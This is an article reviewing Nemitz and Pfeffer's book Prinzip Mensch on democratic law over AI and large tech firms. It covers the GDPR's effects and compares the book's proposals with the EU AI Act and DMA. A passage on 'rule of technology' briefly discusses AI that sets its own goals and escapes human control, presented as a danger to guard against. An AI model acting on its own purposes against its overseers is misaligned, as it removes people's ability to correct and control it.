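# Prinzip Mensch by Paul Nemitz and Matthias Pfeffer: the case for democratic law over AI and large technology companies

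## The book, its authors and its account of technological power

*Prinzip Mensch*, by Paul Nemitz and Matthias Pfeffer, is a German political book about artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies that control it. The title means roughly "the human principle", and the subtitle translates as "power, freedom and democracy in the age of AI". Nemitz and Pfeffer argue that nobody can judge AI by its technical possibilities alone, because a few very large companies decide what most of it is for. They conclude that parliaments must bind these companies with enforceable laws. The Bonn publisher Dietz released the book in July 2020, and a revised English edition, *The Human Imperative*, appeared in 2023.

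Nemitz is a lawyer who was then a principal adviser in the European Commission's justice department. According to *Paul Nemitz*, his profile at the College of Europe, where he teaches, he had earlier been lead director for the reform that produced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. He had also run the Commission's follow-up to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. He belongs to the media and internet policy committee of the German Social Democrats' board. The German government appointed him to its sixteen-member Data Ethics Commission, an independent advisory body.

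Nemitz co-wrote the book in his own name, not for the European Commission. He took the same position in *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (Nemitz, 2018), a journal article that several chapters of the book follow closely, where he states that the opinion is his own and not necessarily the Commission's. His career is still relevant because he led the work on the GDPR, which he and Pfeffer present as a model of good technology law.

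Pfeffer came to the subject from journalism. In Medientage's *Matthias Pfeffer*, an autobiographical note, he says he studied philosophy in Hamburg, reported on wars in Yugoslavia, Iraq and Somalia, and then was managing director and editor-in-chief of the production company Focus TV for twenty years.

The book moves from diagnosis to proposals in seven parts, lettered A to G. After a short introduction, Nemitz and Pfeffer analyse technological power (part B), criticise the world view they find in Silicon Valley (C), describe how the big companies resist law (D) and examine the damage to public debate (E). These four parts take up about 220 pages. Part F is forty pages of philosophy, and part G, under the question "What is to be done?", contains about seventy pages of recommendations for German and European politics. In the foreword to the English edition, Nemitz and Pfeffer report that some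 readers, especially journalists, told them the last part should have come first.

### Jonas, Bloch and the precautionary principle

The title echoes two German works of philosophy, Hans Jonas's *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (in English *The Imperative of Responsibility*) and Ernst Bloch's *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* (*The Principle of Hope*). Both philosophers went into exile, and Nemitz and Pfeffer write that the two works shaped them in their youth. The book draws more on Jonas, who has a section in part B and most of a chapter in part F, while no chapter heading names Bloch. The chapter in part F leads from Jonas's principle of responsibility to Nemitz and Pfeffer's own human principle.

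Jonas observed that tigers, elephants and bacteria have blind power, and that only human beings have power combined with knowledge and choice. From this he derived a duty to control that power. Nemitz and Pfeffer credit him with laying the basis of the precautionary principle, which they say is now a constitutional principle of European law. If a technology may have grave and lasting consequences for people or the environment, politicians have to make the hard decisions needed to prevent them in advance. To do so they need studies of the technology's likely effects, and Nemitz's 2018 paper traces the routine use of such studies in European parliaments back to Jonas.

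Nemitz and Pfeffer also use Jonas's success as evidence against him. Jonas had warned that technical innovation and economic interest, once combined, can override every other concern in a society. Yet legislators turned his idea into law. Nemitz and Pfeffer take this as proof that democracy and law can learn, and that the dominance Jonas feared is a danger but not inevitable. The book's seventy pages of recommendations depend on this point, because they assume that institutions can act on them.

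### Why the control of technology falls to democracy

Nemitz and Pfeffer argue that markets and democracy both assume that free individuals, guided by communication and reason, can reach the best decisions through market and democratic institutions. This assumption fails when somebody distorts or dominates how people form their will, either through the information that reaches them or by manipulating them so directly that it no longer makes sense to call them free. Concentrated technological power makes both possible. Anyone who wants markets and democracy to work must therefore want this power under control, which Nemitz and Pfeffer call a central function of democracy.

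Prinzip Mensch treats AI as one technology among several. Part B lists ten that connect to the internet, including cloud computing, networked sensors, 5G, drones and quantum computers, and Nemitz and Pfeffer want readers to consider all ten together with the business models of the firms that own them. Nemitz had argued more bluntly in 2018 that companies develop AI as an add-on to the existing internet economy, so it would be naive to discuss its theoretical benefits apart from the purposes of those who build it.

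The book's argument depends on the claim that concentrated power distorts the public's will. Nemitz and Pfeffer sometimes claim only that firms which run search, social networks and online advertising could do this, and sometimes that they already do, to a degree that democracy cannot bear. At one point they leave open whether the internet companies already rule in a way incompatible with democracy or whether such rule is still to come, but a few pages earlier they describe today's centralisation of technical power as dramatic.

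Nemitz and Pfeffer are not hostile to technology or business. They argue that a democracy needs innovation and growth because unemployment and poverty feed populism, as the Weimar Republic showed. They even accept that commercial interests may win the public argument about the common good, so long as the parties argue with facts and leave law, democracy and human dignity intact. They consider such a victory illegitimate when a company uses economic power and technology to manipulate or apply pressure. Much ordinary election advertising would also fail this strict standard. The opening chapters do not distinguish persuasion from manipulation any more precisely, although the argument would benefit from a clearer distinction.

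Nemitz and Pfeffer base their concept of power on two classic definitions. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as any chance to carry out one's own will within a social relationship, even against resistance. He saw domination, or rule, as a heightened form of power in which institutions and law make obedience certain. The political theorist Hannah Arendt defined power as the human ability to join with others and act in agreement with them. Drawing on both, Nemitz and Pfeffer speak of technological power wherever technologies make it possible to dominate nature, technical systems, or people's will and communication, and thereby their actions.

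The definition owes much more to Weber than to Arendt. By Arendt's standard, a company that steers its users without their knowledge has no power, because nobody has agreed to anything. Her account does help identify the harm, since such steering damages the talk among citizens from which common action arises. Weber's concept doesn't fully fit either, because Nemitz and Pfeffer read him as saying that law and institutions secure domination, and a search engine has no such backing. They therefore turn to dependence, arguing that people rely on digital technology in every area of life and that this has made it coercive even without AI.

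Nemitz and Pfeffer draw on the German sociologist Heinrich Popitz to explain why technology is central. In *Phänomene der Macht* (1992), Popitz argued that no known principle limits how effective technical action can become, and that the danger people can pose to one another is therefore open-ended too. Whoever decides on the technical design of the environment in which others live can very quickly gain immense power over vast numbers of people. With a nuclear power station, that power also extends over a very long time. Popitz concluded that all control of power in modern societies now depends on controlling technical action.

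Popitz distinguished weapons from techniques for exercising power, such as minefields, electric fences, electronic data processing and centralised power supply. A third kind consists of technical faits accomplis, which some people build and everyone else has to live with. Nemitz and Pfeffer leave open whether the internet is a technique for exercising power or a fait accompli, since Popitz's conclusion covers both. But that conclusion does not mention democracy, and a dictatorship could accept it word for word and put all technology under the control of the party. Nemitz and Pfeffer themselves add the case for parliaments and laws, because they think deliberately slow procedures, with discussion before decision and a separation of powers, are the best protection people have found against the abuse of power.

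### From four sources of corporate power to eight

The companies in question are Google, Apple, Facebook (now Meta), Amazon and Microsoft, which Nemitz and Pfeffer shorten to GAFAM. In his 2018 paper, Nemitz named four sources of their power. The first is money, which pays for lobbying, start-ups and support for universities, journalism and civil society. The second is control of the infrastructure of public debate. No candidate for office can do without their services, and by his figures Google and Facebook together were taking more than 80 per cent of new advertising revenue of the kind that once financed the press. The third is their detailed profiles of individuals. The fourth is their dominance in turning AI research into usable services, which happens out of public view even where the research is public.

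Two years later the list in the book had doubled. Side by side, the two lists match up as follows.

| Nemitz, 2018 | Nemitz and Pfeffer, 2020 |
|---|---|
| Money | The companies' unequalled wealth and market value; buying up, imitating or displacing rival innovation; political influence |
| Control of the infrastructure of public debate | Control of the electronic public sphere and of journalism |
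| Personal data and profiling | Data profiles and behavioural predictions about everyone |
| Dominance in AI development and integration | Dominance in innovation that integrates AI into whole systems |
| No counterpart | Network and lock-in effects of platforms |
| No counterpart | The ideology of total technical feasibility |

Two of the four sources of power added to the list come from splitting money into three. The network and lock-in effects are new. A network effect exists where a service becomes more useful to each person as more people join it, and lock-in exists where leaving means losing contacts or data. Together they explain why competition does not erode the companies' other advantages over time, as a sceptic would otherwise expect it to. About half of the twenty pages on the eight sources cover data profiles, where Nemitz and Pfeffer draw on Shoshana Zuboff, the American business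 scholar who wrote about "surveillance capitalism". Nemitz insisted in 2018 that the sources count in combination, and the point is fair, because many companies are rich but few of them also carry a nation's political conversation.

The other addition is a set of beliefs, the "Californian Ideology". Nemitz traces it to the youth movement of the 1960s, part of which rejected politics in Washington and IBM's large central computers, and hoped that decentralised technology would bring personal freedom. The personal computer seemed to fulfil that hope. In 1996 John Perry Barlow presented his "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" at the World Economic Forum, telling governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Part C of the book follows the ideology through Stewart Brand, whose *Whole Earth Catalog* Nemitz and Pfeffer sum up as technology instead of politics, to the investor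 Peter Thiel and to Ray Kurzweil of Google, who in their view puts technology in the place of the human being. They name cybernetics (the theory of control and feedback in machines and living things), social Darwinism and neoliberal game theory as its intellectual sources.

Unlike the other items in the list, which are money, data and market position, the belief helps the companies by making law look illegitimate. If technology solves problems better than politics, and if politicians do not understand the internet, then regulation is both needless and ignorant. Ironically, firms that centralise adopted the vocabulary of a movement for decentralisation. It is harder to say how much of the companies' disregard for law the ideology explains. Nemitz himself named a second cause, the doctrine of "disruptive innovation" in business schools, and a firm may also ignore a rule simply because doing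 so saves money.

### Rule by technology and rule of technology

Nemitz and Pfeffer use the term rule by technology (*Herrschaft durch Technik*) for the power of people, companies and states that use technology to dominate others. They distinguish it from rule of technology (*Herrschaft der Technik*), in which a system that learns and steers itself would come to set its own purposes and stop serving those of its makers and owners. According to a chapter heading, rule by technology comes before rule of technology.

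Their main reason is timing. Companies and governments already dominate people by technical means, while nobody knows when a machine could do so for its own ends. Nemitz and Pfeffer point to GAFAM and, as the most dramatic case, China. Another reason concerns method. Any study of a technology's likely effects has to consider who holds power over it, because these people determine the purposes for which it is developed, sold and used. A forecast about AI in the abstract leaves out who holds this power, which is the easiest part to observe.

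Nemitz and Pfeffer write that both forms of rule need urgent attention, including the more distant one, and their own principles require this view. Under the precautionary principle, politicians should act on possible grave harm before it is certain, and a machine beyond human control would be about as grave as harm can get. The later danger may also need longer preparation. Ranking the two by date therefore shows which one people already suffer from, but not how to divide effort between them.

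In 2020 Nemitz and Pfeffer collected forecasts of when AI would reach human level, but did not choose between them. Kurzweil gave even odds for 2029. The Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh settled on 2062 after surveying researchers. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected it to take at least another eighty years, though he warned that it could also come tomorrow, as nuclear fission did after experts had thought it impossible. A prominent researcher who would not be named told them that AI would win "every game" within five to ten years, possibly including stock market speculation and elections. Others believed that neural networks, the method behind most current AI, had little room left to improve. That last view has aged worst, since the chatbots that arrived from late 2022 are neural networks.

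Nemitz and Pfeffer also draw on Russell for the control problem, the question of how people can keep control of a very capable AI. They adopt his answer that even a system that could set its own goals must ask a human being how to proceed whenever a decision involves values or a balance between principles. They add that AI cannot weigh principles on its own, and must not. They demand tests and safeguards before anyone switches on software that might set its own goals, to ensure that it can never take command of itself or control of people. Otherwise, they write, referring to the British mathematician I. J. Good and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, such software would be humanity's last invention.

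The phrase sounds more final here than in Good's 1965 essay. Good meant that a machine cleverer than any human would take over inventing, so people would not need to invent anything further, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Nemitz and Pfeffer are concerned with that condition, so borrowing the phrase does not weaken their argument.

Nemitz and Pfeffer's most accurate prediction concerned OpenAI, a company outside the five and then known mainly to specialists. Microsoft had just entered a large alliance with it, and they guessed from this that a good deal would happen within ten years. They advised readers to watch OpenAI's work on persuasive machine-written language in particular, because text that nobody can recognise as artificial affects the core of human autonomy and democracy. Such a machine connects the two kinds of rule, because people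 can use it to pursue their own aims even if it has none.

### The Cambridge Analytica example

Nemitz and Pfeffer cite Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union as proof that technological power already influences elections. Zuboff had described an "instrumental power" to manipulate behaviour, which the big companies gain by collecting and analysing personal data on a mass scale. Citing investigations by the House of Commons, Nemitz and Pfeffer write that this power influenced the Brexit vote very substantially. In their account, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica exercised it by using Facebook data in a covert campaign to appeal to voters individually, according to their inclinations.

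Three months after the book came out, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached a different conclusion. After reviewing 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, the ICO (2020) found in its closing letter to Parliament that Cambridge Analytica and its parent company SCL had taken no part in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). The firm's limited work for the campaign group Leave.EU consisted of an analysis of UKIP's membership data. The Facebook data it had bought from a Cambridge academic covered about 30 million registered voters in the United States, so it could not have been used in the British campaign. Elizabeth Denham, the Commissioner, added that she had found nothing to change her earlier view, so the doubts predated the letter.

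At a January 2021 hearing, published as the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Online harms and the ethics of data* (2021), the MP Kevin Brennan pressed Denham about AggregateIQ. This Canadian firm had built campaign software for SCL and placed Facebook advertisements for Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the EU. New documents seemed to show closer ties between AggregateIQ and SCL, and Canada's privacy commissioner had found that AggregateIQ unlawfully used data from SCL. Denham accepted that the new material might be relevant, but she stood by her finding. She said AggregateIQ had held some British data, but her office had seen no close relationship between it and Cambridge Analytica at the time of the referendum.

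The sentence in the book is wrong, according to the best available evidence, but a similar claim is true. Vote Leave gave personal data to AggregateIQ, which used Facebook's standard commercial tools to find other users who resembled the people on its lists. This was targeted political advertising on a GAFAM platform, but nothing in the ICO's letter shows that it changed the result.

The modest version of the argument does not need the Cambridge Analytica example. If concentrated technological power could distort the formation of a people's will, and the harm would be grave and hard to reverse, the precautionary principle already requires legislators to act. Denham cleared Cambridge Analytica of a part in the referendum but also wrote of systemic vulnerabilities in Britain's democratic system. Without the example, the stronger claim that such distortion already decides votes loses its most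 famous piece of evidence.

It also loses some of its plausibility because the ICO examined how well the methods worked. Cambridge Analytica relied mostly on free, widely used software. Its models' predictions were probably much less accurate for people outside the training data than for people in it, and its own staff doubted what their managers told the public. A company can have a detailed profile of a voter and still have little influence on how that person votes. The dependence of candidates and newspapers on a few platforms, which Nemitz described in 2018, is better documented than any power to steer what individuals think, and it better supports Nemitz and Pfeffer's claim that the concentration of power is a problem now.

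## Why the authors want binding law and not ethics codes

By 2018 there were many proposals for governing AI, but most of them were codes of ethics. In a section of his paper that year, Nemitz explained why he thought such codes could not govern AI adequately. A chapter in the last part of Prinzip Mensch has the same title as that section.

1. AI affects people's basic rights and the public debate on which democracy depends.
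2. Under the essentiality principle (*Wesentlichkeitsprinzip*), parliament must pass a law on any matter that is essential, either because it concerns basic rights or because it is important to the state.
3. Ethics codes have no democratic legitimacy, and no court or authority can enforce them.
4. The companies that control AI have resisted even binding rules and sometimes broken them.
5. Ethics may therefore demand more than the law does, but it may never replace the law.

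The argument relies mostly on the essentiality principle. In constitutional law, this principle mainly stops ministers from deciding essential matters without parliament. One of Nemitz's examples is a British ruling that the government could not take certain Brexit decisions on its own. Extending the principle to private companies requires a further justification.

Near the end of the paper, Nemitz argues that AI will increasingly make or prepare decisions that people used to make according to rules, so its programs will contain rules everyone has to live by. He concludes that these programs must pass the same tests as a law, including respect for basic rights and for the rest of the law. This is convincing for a system that decides who gets a loan or a benefit, but much less so for one that sorts holiday photographs. The principle also determines only who decides, so a parliament could examine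 some use of AI and choose not to regulate it.

Nemitz cites two European Commission decisions as evidence that the companies disregard binding rules. The Commission fined Facebook 110 million euros for giving misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp, and it found that Apple owed Ireland 13 billion euros in unpaid taxes. The Facebook case fits the claim well, but the Apple case fits it less well because the Commission found that Ireland had broken the rules by granting illegal tax benefits. A sceptic could also ask why companies that ignore existing laws would obey new ones. Nemitz answers that the state can force them to, provided that the penalties are a deterrent and the authorities impose them.

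### Does ethics work delay legislation?

Nemitz called ethics codes insufficient and also criticized the companies for starting to finance work on AI ethics. He called this "a move of genius" that made them appear well-intentioned while it delayed work on a law. The book repeats the charge in a chapter heading.

Nemitz's evidence is circumstantial. The British roboticist Alan Winfield had counted ten ethics codes for robots and AI by December 2017. A European advisory group and the French data protection authority had since published more, and the Commission's new expert group was about to add another. Nemitz thought this was enough material to start deciding which problems needed a law. Internet companies had long asked legislators to spare an infant technology, and he recognised the same tactic in the pleas now made for AI, which some of the richest companies in the world were developing.

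This shows that the companies had a motive, but not that they caused a delay. Several of the codes came from public bodies, and Nemitz names no bill that a parliament postponed because of them. He also reports that Microsoft called for AI legislation in January 2018, and explains this by self-interest too, since large firms can influence a law and then use it to hold back smaller rivals. If both funding ethics and asking for law count as self-interest, it is hard to say what behaviour would refute the charge. His practical demand doesn't depend on that charge. He wants everyone in the debate to disclose any job, funding or other benefit from an interested company, so that the audience can judge.

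The legal scholar Elettra Bietti defended ethics on other grounds in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, a conference paper of January 2020. She accepted that companies engage in "ethics washing", using ethics boards and principles as a façade to ward off regulation. But she thought that many critics had wrongly turned to "ethics bashing", treating moral philosophy itself as public relations or as a rival to politics. For Bietti, ethics is a way of working out what people ought to do. It can be used to criticise a company's ethics board as easily as to defend one, and it helps people compare policies, including laws.

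This criticism applies only partly to Nemitz. He welcomes ethics inside companies and says that ethical rules can be precursors of legal ones. But by "ethics" he nearly always means a code that somebody adopts, which Bietti argues is a small part of the subject. His own argument needs the rest of it, because the essentiality principle leaves the decision to parliament, whose members still have to work out what is fair. The book's forty pages of philosophy suggest that he and Pfeffer would agree.

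### Google Spain and the excuse of automation

Nemitz's main legal example is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Spain and Google* (2014). In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to the Spanish data protection agency that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998. The pages announced a property auction to recover social security debts, which he said had been resolved for years. The agency let the newspaper keep the pages online because a ministry had ordered the announcement, but it upheld the complaint against Google. Google challenged the decision in a Spanish court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

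According to Nemitz, Google first argued that European law did not apply because servers in California produced the search results. It then denied that its search engine processed data in the legal sense. Nemitz interprets this as a claim that the company had no control over the selection and no responsibility for it because an algorithm made it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. It held that a search engine operator determines the purposes and means of its activity, and must therefore ensure, within its powers and capabilities, that the activity complies with the directive. The directive's definition of processing already included automatic operations. According to *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, a case note from the London barristers' chambers 5RB, it made no difference that Google had no control over the content of the pages it indexed.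 The directive also applied even though the processing took place elsewhere, because Google's Spanish subsidiary sold the advertising that went with the searches, and the court found the two activities inextricably linked.

Nemitz calls this the leading case against any attempt to separate responsibility for an autonomous AI from those who created it and put it into commercial use. That is a generous reading, because the case concerned a search engine that Google ran continuously and from which it could remove a link. The judges did not have to decide who is liable when a system that keeps learning after its sale causes damage that nobody foresaw, and elsewhere in the paper Nemitz treats this as an open question for an expert group. The judgment does rule out the simpler excuse that a company is not responsible for a decision because a machine made it.

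### Must a machine identify itself in a political debate?

In Nemitz's example of how the essentiality principle leads to a particular law, a program joins an online political discussion and the other participants mistake it for a person.

The first step is to ask whether machines that pass for people affect a basic right or an important interest of the state. Nemitz thinks they do, because democracy depends on open discussion among human beings, and such machines distort it. He doesn't explain why it matters who is speaking if the argument is good. One reason is that people also learn from a discussion what their fellow citizens think. A single operator with ten thousand artificial voices can mislead them about that, even if every sentence is true.

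Nemitz next asks whether existing law already deals with the problem, and he does not always conclude that new legislation is needed. He found the GDPR sufficient for AI that processes personal data, and he was optimistic about the existing rules on discrimination and consumer protection. But for machines in political debate, he found no law that would ensure people knew whether they were talking to a machine.

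Nemitz and Pfeffer therefore argue that a new law is necessary. It should require disclosure, punish concealment (especially impersonating humans), and make major platform operators responsible for transparency on their services. The EU has since included a disclosure duty in its AI Act.

The example leaves the legislator with some difficulties. Many people now write with the help of AI, and a citizen who uses a program to polish a letter to a newspaper is not a machine posing as a person. A platform that has to detect machines may also demand proof of identity from everyone, which would harm people with good reasons to remain anonymous. The essentiality principle explains why a parliament should settle these questions instead of a platform, but it does not determine the answers.

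*The Open Future and its Enemies* (Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz, 2026), a later book written with Jürgen Pfeffer, takes a stricter position. It argues that AI has no right to offensive speech, because freedom of expression is a human right, and that the law should shut down systems that flood public debate with lies or illegal statements. Cases in which a person claims the machine's words as his own will be harder to decide.

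### The same act by a person and by an AI

Nemitz also proposed a general rule that any act illegal for a human being should be illegal for an AI, leaving aside subjective elements such as intent and negligence. The book has a section on the same idea, under a heading which states that what is unlawful for people cannot be lawful for AI. The rule is appealing because nobody could escape a prohibition by using a machine to do the forbidden act, and developers would know what was prohibited without waiting for a special law on each kind of system.

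Fraud is a hard case for this rule because it can look the same to an onlooker as an honest mistake. Suppose a seller tells a customer that a used car has never been in an accident. The statement is false, but the customer believes it and pays too much. If the seller knew the truth and wanted the money, this is fraud. If he had misread the papers, he may owe the customer compensation, but he is not a fraudster.

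A sales chatbot might make the same statement. If the rule means that the outward elements of an offence are enough, every costly error by a chatbot is an illegal act of the same kind as fraud, including errors that an honest human seller could make without committing a crime. If the rule covers only acts that are illegal regardless of intent, it does not cover fraud, even by a chatbot designed to deceive customers. Nemitz's phrase "objective level" favours the first, stricter reading.

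That reading is defensible if illegality has limited consequences. The operator would have to correct the statement, refund the customer and repair the system, whatever anyone had intended. Punishment would depend on whether somebody had built or used the chatbot to deceive. The rule would then impose strict responsibility for outcomes and consider human intent only when deciding on punishment. Nemitz does not spell out this distinction, and without it the rule is too simple to put into a statute.

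It also cannot replace specific legislation on AI. A person may take part in a political debate under a false name without saying that he is human. Nemitz wants a stricter rule for machines, which would have to disclose that they are machines.

### Is law too slow and too vague?

Nemitz argues that a good law doesn't have to keep up with technology, because it can state duties in general terms that cover later inventions. He is answering critics of regulation, who often say that technology changes faster than any parliament can legislate. His model of technology-neutral law is the GDPR, which protects any data that make a person identifiable. In 2018, researchers at Facebook published a tool that mapped moving human bodies in about 5,000 points. Nemitz expected such tools to make people recognisable from behind by their shape and movements. Data about someone's gait would then become personal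 data, and the GDPR would apply without any change to its text.

Google Spain is better evidence than this forecast. The Spanish court pointed out that the search technologies had appeared after the directive was published. The directive still covered them, but the judgment came four years after the complaint. Parliament may not have to rewrite a general law when technology changes, but people still have to wait for a court to interpret it.

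More seriously, the case brings technology-neutral law into conflict with the essentiality principle. Legislators were still discussing a "right to be forgotten" as part of the data protection reform when the judges in effect declared that it already existed, as JD Supra's *Court defines its territorial reach* reported at the time. The judges did so against the advice of their own Advocate General. The right can extend to links to lawfully published information, and some legal scholars objected that the court had paid too little attention to freedom of expression. The balance between privacy and free speech is among the most essential matters, yet judges struck it before parliament had finished its work. Judges will decide such matters before parliament more often when laws are more general.

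Engineers make a different complaint, that laws are too imprecise to build from. Nemitz thinks they misunderstand what laws are. Legislators negotiated the GDPR over four years, with nearly 4,000 requests for amendments, and the result was a compromise, as it should be in a democracy. People apply the law and judges interpret it, so it does not need the precision of computer code. He also noticed that lobbyists had attacked the drafts both for giving too little legal certainty and for being too prescriptive, and inferred that they wanted no law at all.

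Even though the lobbyists act in bad faith, engineers who want to comply still need to know what the law requires. *Tracking in apps' privacy policies* (2021) reports that most of the apps examined shared data with outside companies while users were opening the privacy policy, possibly in breach of the GDPR. The study calls for practical guidance on what the GDPR means technically. It notes that legal scholars had widely criticised the regulation's failure to influence how developers write software, although it explicitly requires data protection by design. Nemitz likes to say that architects have to learn the building code. His comparison also supports more detailed guidance, since a building code is useful to architects because it goes into detail. In 2026 Pfeffer and colleagues conceded that open, technology-neutral rules bring less legal certainty in the present. Official guidance can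 provide some of that certainty while the law itself stays general.

### Does law harm innovation?

The economic objection is the only one of the three that researchers have tried to measure. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. Around the time the GDPR took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps disappeared. Afterwards, the number of new apps per quarter was 47.2 per cent lower.

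The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 per cent of use, so few people will have missed them. Janßen and colleagues worried more about the apps that never appeared, because developers cannot tell in advance which of their products will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. They used a model of how people choose between apps to estimate that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from the app market by about a third. This estimate excludes any gain in privacy that consumers do not notice.

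The study's weak point is that it has no control group. The GDPR also binds foreign companies that process the data of people in the EU, and Janßen and colleagues could find no part of the world unaffected by it. In the year after it took effect, 42.1 per cent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. Either the GDPR had much the same effect everywhere, or something else caused the apps to disappear.

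Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, proposed that Google caused the fall in the number of apps in its Play Store. Google had begun to remove outdated and low-quality apps on a large scale, and the store lost 116,654 apps in a single day more than a month before the GDPR applied. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018. They added that Europe produced less than 18 per cent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of its apps.

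Their explanation accounts better for the apps that disappeared than for the fall in new ones. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's removals don't apply. The decline in new apps began before May 2018, which they attribute to developers preparing for the law, and it continued in Google's store into 2020. A market that was filling up might show a similar decline. Their survey of 650 German app developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR almost certainly prevented some apps, but 47.2 per cent is not a reliable measure of how many.

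The GDPR's benefits are no easier to establish. Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the law's introduction. They found limited change in third-party tracking (the collection and sharing of data about users' behaviour), which a few large companies still dominated. This is awkward for Nemitz, who predicted in 2018 that the GDPR would push innovation towards privacy, as environmental law pushed industry towards cleaner products. Janßen and colleagues did find a modest improvement. The share of new apps that asked for at least one privacy-sensitive permission fell from roughly 50 to 44 per cent, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend.

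Pfeffer and colleagues argue that a lack of rules has subsidised the digital industry for thirty years, though by 2026 complaints of overregulation had become common in European politics. Weak enforcement of data protection and competition law allowed American companies to dominate Europe and buy up the start-ups that might have challenged them. Pfeffer and colleagues also reject the demand that legislators wait for evidence of harm, because the technology moves fast and the evidence may come too late. The American alternative, in which courts award enormous damages after the event, also has considerable costs. Pfeffer and colleagues call it propaganda to say that Europe regulates while America and China innovate, and point to European work on open-source software and decentralised social networks. They argue that Europe needs sensible regulation together with investment incentives and a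 unified capital market.

Much of this is plausible, but it leaves out what compliance will cost a small developer. The Germans in the survey complained of paperwork, legal advice and data protection officers, expenses that a company of Google's size can easily afford. Nemitz had already acknowledged in 2018 that binding law can help dominant firms hold back newcomers. He and his co-authors want a European economy of many small and medium-sized firms, so they have their own reasons to ask who bears the cost of a law, even when a parliament was right to pass it.

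## The book's proposals compared with EU law

In July 2020, when Nemitz and Pfeffer published their recommendations, the EU had the GDPR but no law on AI and no special rules for the largest platforms. It has since passed the AI Act, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, and the 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets duties for the largest online platforms. Nemitz set out the AI proposals in detail in his 2018 paper. The platform proposals appear as section headings in part G of the book's 2020 edition.

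| Proposal | EU law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parliaments assess a risky technology before its use | No such duty | Left out |
| Developers and users assess the impact of their AI | AI Act, Articles 9, 27 and 55 | Adopted in part |
| Affected people receive an explanation | AI Act, Article 86 | Adopted in part |
| Approval and monitoring as for medicines | AI Act, Articles 43, 72 and 73 | Monitoring adopted, outside approval mostly left out |
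| Machines in political debate identify themselves | AI Act, Article 50 | Adopted in part |
| What is illegal for people is illegal for AI | No general clause | Left out |
| Messengers and social networks interconnect | DMA, Article 7 | Adopted for messengers only |
| Platforms stay neutral | DMA, Article 6 | Largely adopted |
| Platforms separate their lines of business | DMA, Article 18 | Possible as a last resort |
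| Uniform rules make online election advertising transparent | Regulation 2024/900 | Adopted |
| Companies must tell legislators the truth | No such duty | Left out |

### Impact assessment at three levels

Nemitz wanted parliaments to have experts study high-risk technologies, ideally before anyone deploys them, so that legislators could decide which laws were needed. He distinguished this from the EU's usual impact assessment, which examines a draft law rather than a technology. The AI Act does not provide for such studies. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses every year, but by then the systems are already on the market. The European Parliament has a panel that commissions studies of new technologies, but companies do not have to wait for its results before deploying them.

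The Act is much closer to Nemitz's proposal for developers and users. He wanted to extend the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for some processing of personal data to all effects of AI on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. Under Article 27, certain users must work out in advance whom the system will affect, what harm it could do and how people will supervise it, and then report the results to the supervisory authority.

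Article 27 of the AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess how those systems affect people's rights. It covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It does not cover political consultancies, although the Act classes systems intended to influence votes as high-risk. A consultancy's supplier has duties under Article 9, but the consultancy can use the system without assessing its effect on rights. Nemitz had named the "democratic and political sphere" as one of the areas that most clearly warranted an assessment.

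Article 55 partly makes up for this by requiring the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to society as a whole. Nemitz also wanted companies and authorities to publish their assessments wherever AI exercises public power or reaches a wide public. Under the Act, public authorities enter a summary in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public.

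Nemitz demanded that individuals have a right to learn how an AI works, what logic it follows and how it affects their interests, even if it processes no personal data. Article 86 of the AI Act grants a narrower right. A person can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, but only if the system belongs to one of the listed high-risk uses and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Nemitz also argued that a public authority may not use a program whose decisions nobody can explain, because the authority has to give reasons for its decisions. The Act contains no such ban, but it requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users to interpret the results.

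### Approval and monitoring on the model of medicines

Nemitz suggested that AI might need the same kind of supervision as medicines. A drug company must test its product and get approval before selling it, then monitor the drug's effects on patients for as long as it is on sale. The AI Act adopts this monitoring requirement for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on how these systems perform in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents.

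EU law differs from the book's proposals on approval, because Article 43 of the AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems certify their own compliance. Pfeffer and colleagues call this a huge gift to the industry, especially to American companies. They compare the danger of AI to that of nuclear power and object to the "complete absence" of independent checks before sale, even for high-risk AI.

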